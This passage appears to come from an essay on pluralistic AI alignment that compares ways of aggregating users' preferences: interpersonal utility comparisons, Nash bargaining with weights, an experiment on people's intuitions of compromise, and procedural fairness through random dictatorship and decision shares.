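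Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends comparing utility between people. It suggests using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as the unit, an idea drawn from the economist Francis Edgeworth. Bradley–Terry rewards are a little like this, but they reflect how carefully people choose as well as what they feel.

Harsanyi's argument refutes the claim that interpersonal comparisons are meaningless, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should rely on them. Harsanyi concedes that errors are most likely when we judge people whose culture and social background are very different from our own, and these are the users for whom pluralistic alignment matters most. He also admits that we may be unable to decide some cases, such as whether the admirers of an obscure form of abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

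There may also be no neutral unit to use. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* shows that one population can have several common units, which lead to different sums, and choosing between them takes a further economic or moral judgment. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that if people can pay each other in something they all value equally, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both maximise the total surplus and split it equally. Money, the obvious candidate, doesn't meet that condition because it doesn't mean the same to rich and poor people. Elokda and colleagues report that William Vickrey proposed congestion pricing for New York in 1952, but Manhattan adopted it only in 2025, after protests and lawsuits over whom it would hurt. The peak toll was $9, down from a proposed $15.

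Another reply is that equal influence was never meant to measure welfare. Elections give the same vote to a person who hardly cares about the result and a person whose livelihood depends on it, so that citizens don't have to prove to an official how much they care before their vote counts. This is a good argument for Borda scores or majority rules on questions where users have equal standing, such as how a model should discuss a contested political issue. It's weaker when some users clearly have more at stake, as with the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant.

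A developer who has good evidence about stakes can use it openly without giving up scale invariance. Elokda and colleagues raise each user's gain in the Nash product to the power of that user's weight, and suggest a higher weight for emergency carers who need a fast lane. In the running example, with a refusal as the baseline and Ana's weight at 1, B remains the choice as long as Ben's weight is between 0.86 and 1.43, so moderate disagreement about Ben's stakes doesn't change the result.

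### What people choose as a compromise

One could also ask people which rule they find fair. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, told American participants that a local health department was considering three proposals, each of which would affect three equally large groups. The proposals reduced waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or added years of life. Participants chose the "best compromise". In one scenario the groups would save these amounts per visit:

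| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal two, and the Nash product favours proposal three. In the main experiment, Moore and colleagues used 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagree, and collected 216 answers for each way of presenting them. When participants saw only numbers, 116 answers (54%) agreed with the product and 37 (17%) with the sum. The rest went to a proposal that neither rule favoured. Some participants also saw charts showing the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both. Between 67% and 76% of their answers agreed with the product, even when the only chart showed areas.

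The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. In scenarios where both rules favour the same proposal, 42% of answers picked it without a chart, compared with 64% to 76% with one. The participants were also unusually good at reading charts, since only 646 of 3,239 candidates passed the qualifying test.

The experiment is good evidence that these participants didn't see the largest total as the best compromise, but much weaker evidence for the Nash product in particular. Moore and colleagues compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product wherever the two rules disagreed, but at two of the penalty sizes tested the rules never disagreed. The answers therefore fit a sum with either of those penalties just as well, and such a sum requires a common unit.

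The experiment also couldn't test scale invariance, because all three groups' outcomes were in the same dollars, minutes or years. To test it, one could multiply one group's savings by ten in every proposal. The product would favour the same proposal as before, but people who can see the dollar amounts might well change their minds. The study also avoided the baseline problem by stating every outcome as an improvement on the present. Popular approval doesn't settle what is fair either, because using it to choose a rule amounts to a vote on voting rules, which someone in the minority could reasonably reject.

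Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing datasets of moral judgments and found that the rules gave different results in 0.7% to 1.5% of cases. They also note that when Bakker and colleagues trained a model to write consensus statements in 2022, it made little difference whether people's predicted agreement was combined by the sum, the product or the lowest value.

### A share in the decision

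So far, fairness has concerned what users get. Caiata and colleagues argue that it should also concern who decides. They cite research by the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, who describe a woman who left traffic court angry even though the court dismissed her ticket, because the judge had never listened to her evidence.

Caiata and colleagues define a user's decision share as the total probability that a policy gives to that user's favourite responses. A policy is procedurally fair if we can divide its probability equally among users so that each user's part goes entirely to their favourites. When every user has a single favourite, the procedurally fair policy is random dictatorship. When users have several equally good favourites, the method maximises the product of decision shares, which gives more probability to responses that are favourites of many users.

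In 7,776 simulated problems, procedurally fair policies achieved an average of 97% of the highest possible total reward. Policies that maximised the Nash product achieved almost 100%, but scored only 0.82 on procedural fairness, where 1 means that every user has a full share. In a problem based on the rankings of 50 real voters, the procedurally fair policy achieved only 90% of the maximum total reward. The simulations gave every user rewards on one common scale, so they provide little evidence about how much total reward is lost under procedural fairness when users' stakes differ.

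In the running example, procedural fairness requires a coin toss between A and C, even though B is better for Ana and no worse for Ben. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses for the sake of equal representation and deny that a good second choice can make up for unequal representation. A theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980, reported by Elokda and colleagues, gives their position some support. It shows that the only rules that meet three conditions are those that pick a user at random and follow that user's wishes. The rule must work for all possible rewards over three or more outcomes, make honesty every user's best strategy, and never produce an outcome that another outcome improves on for one user without hurting anyone else. The coin toss meets the last condition because no other outcome improves on A or C in this way, although B improves on the average result of the toss.

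The dependence on exact favourites is harder to accept. If Ana's joint favourites were A and B, and Ben's were B and C, the method would always choose B. If Ana then came to like A slightly more than B, and Ben came to like C slightly more than B, the method would toss a coin between A and C. Both could lose a great deal over a difference they barely notice.

The woman in court wanted the judge to consider her reasons, so it's also doubtful that what she lacked was a share in the decision. If each of a million users gets their favourite response one time in a million, they all have an equal share in the decision, but their reasons have been considered no more than hers were.
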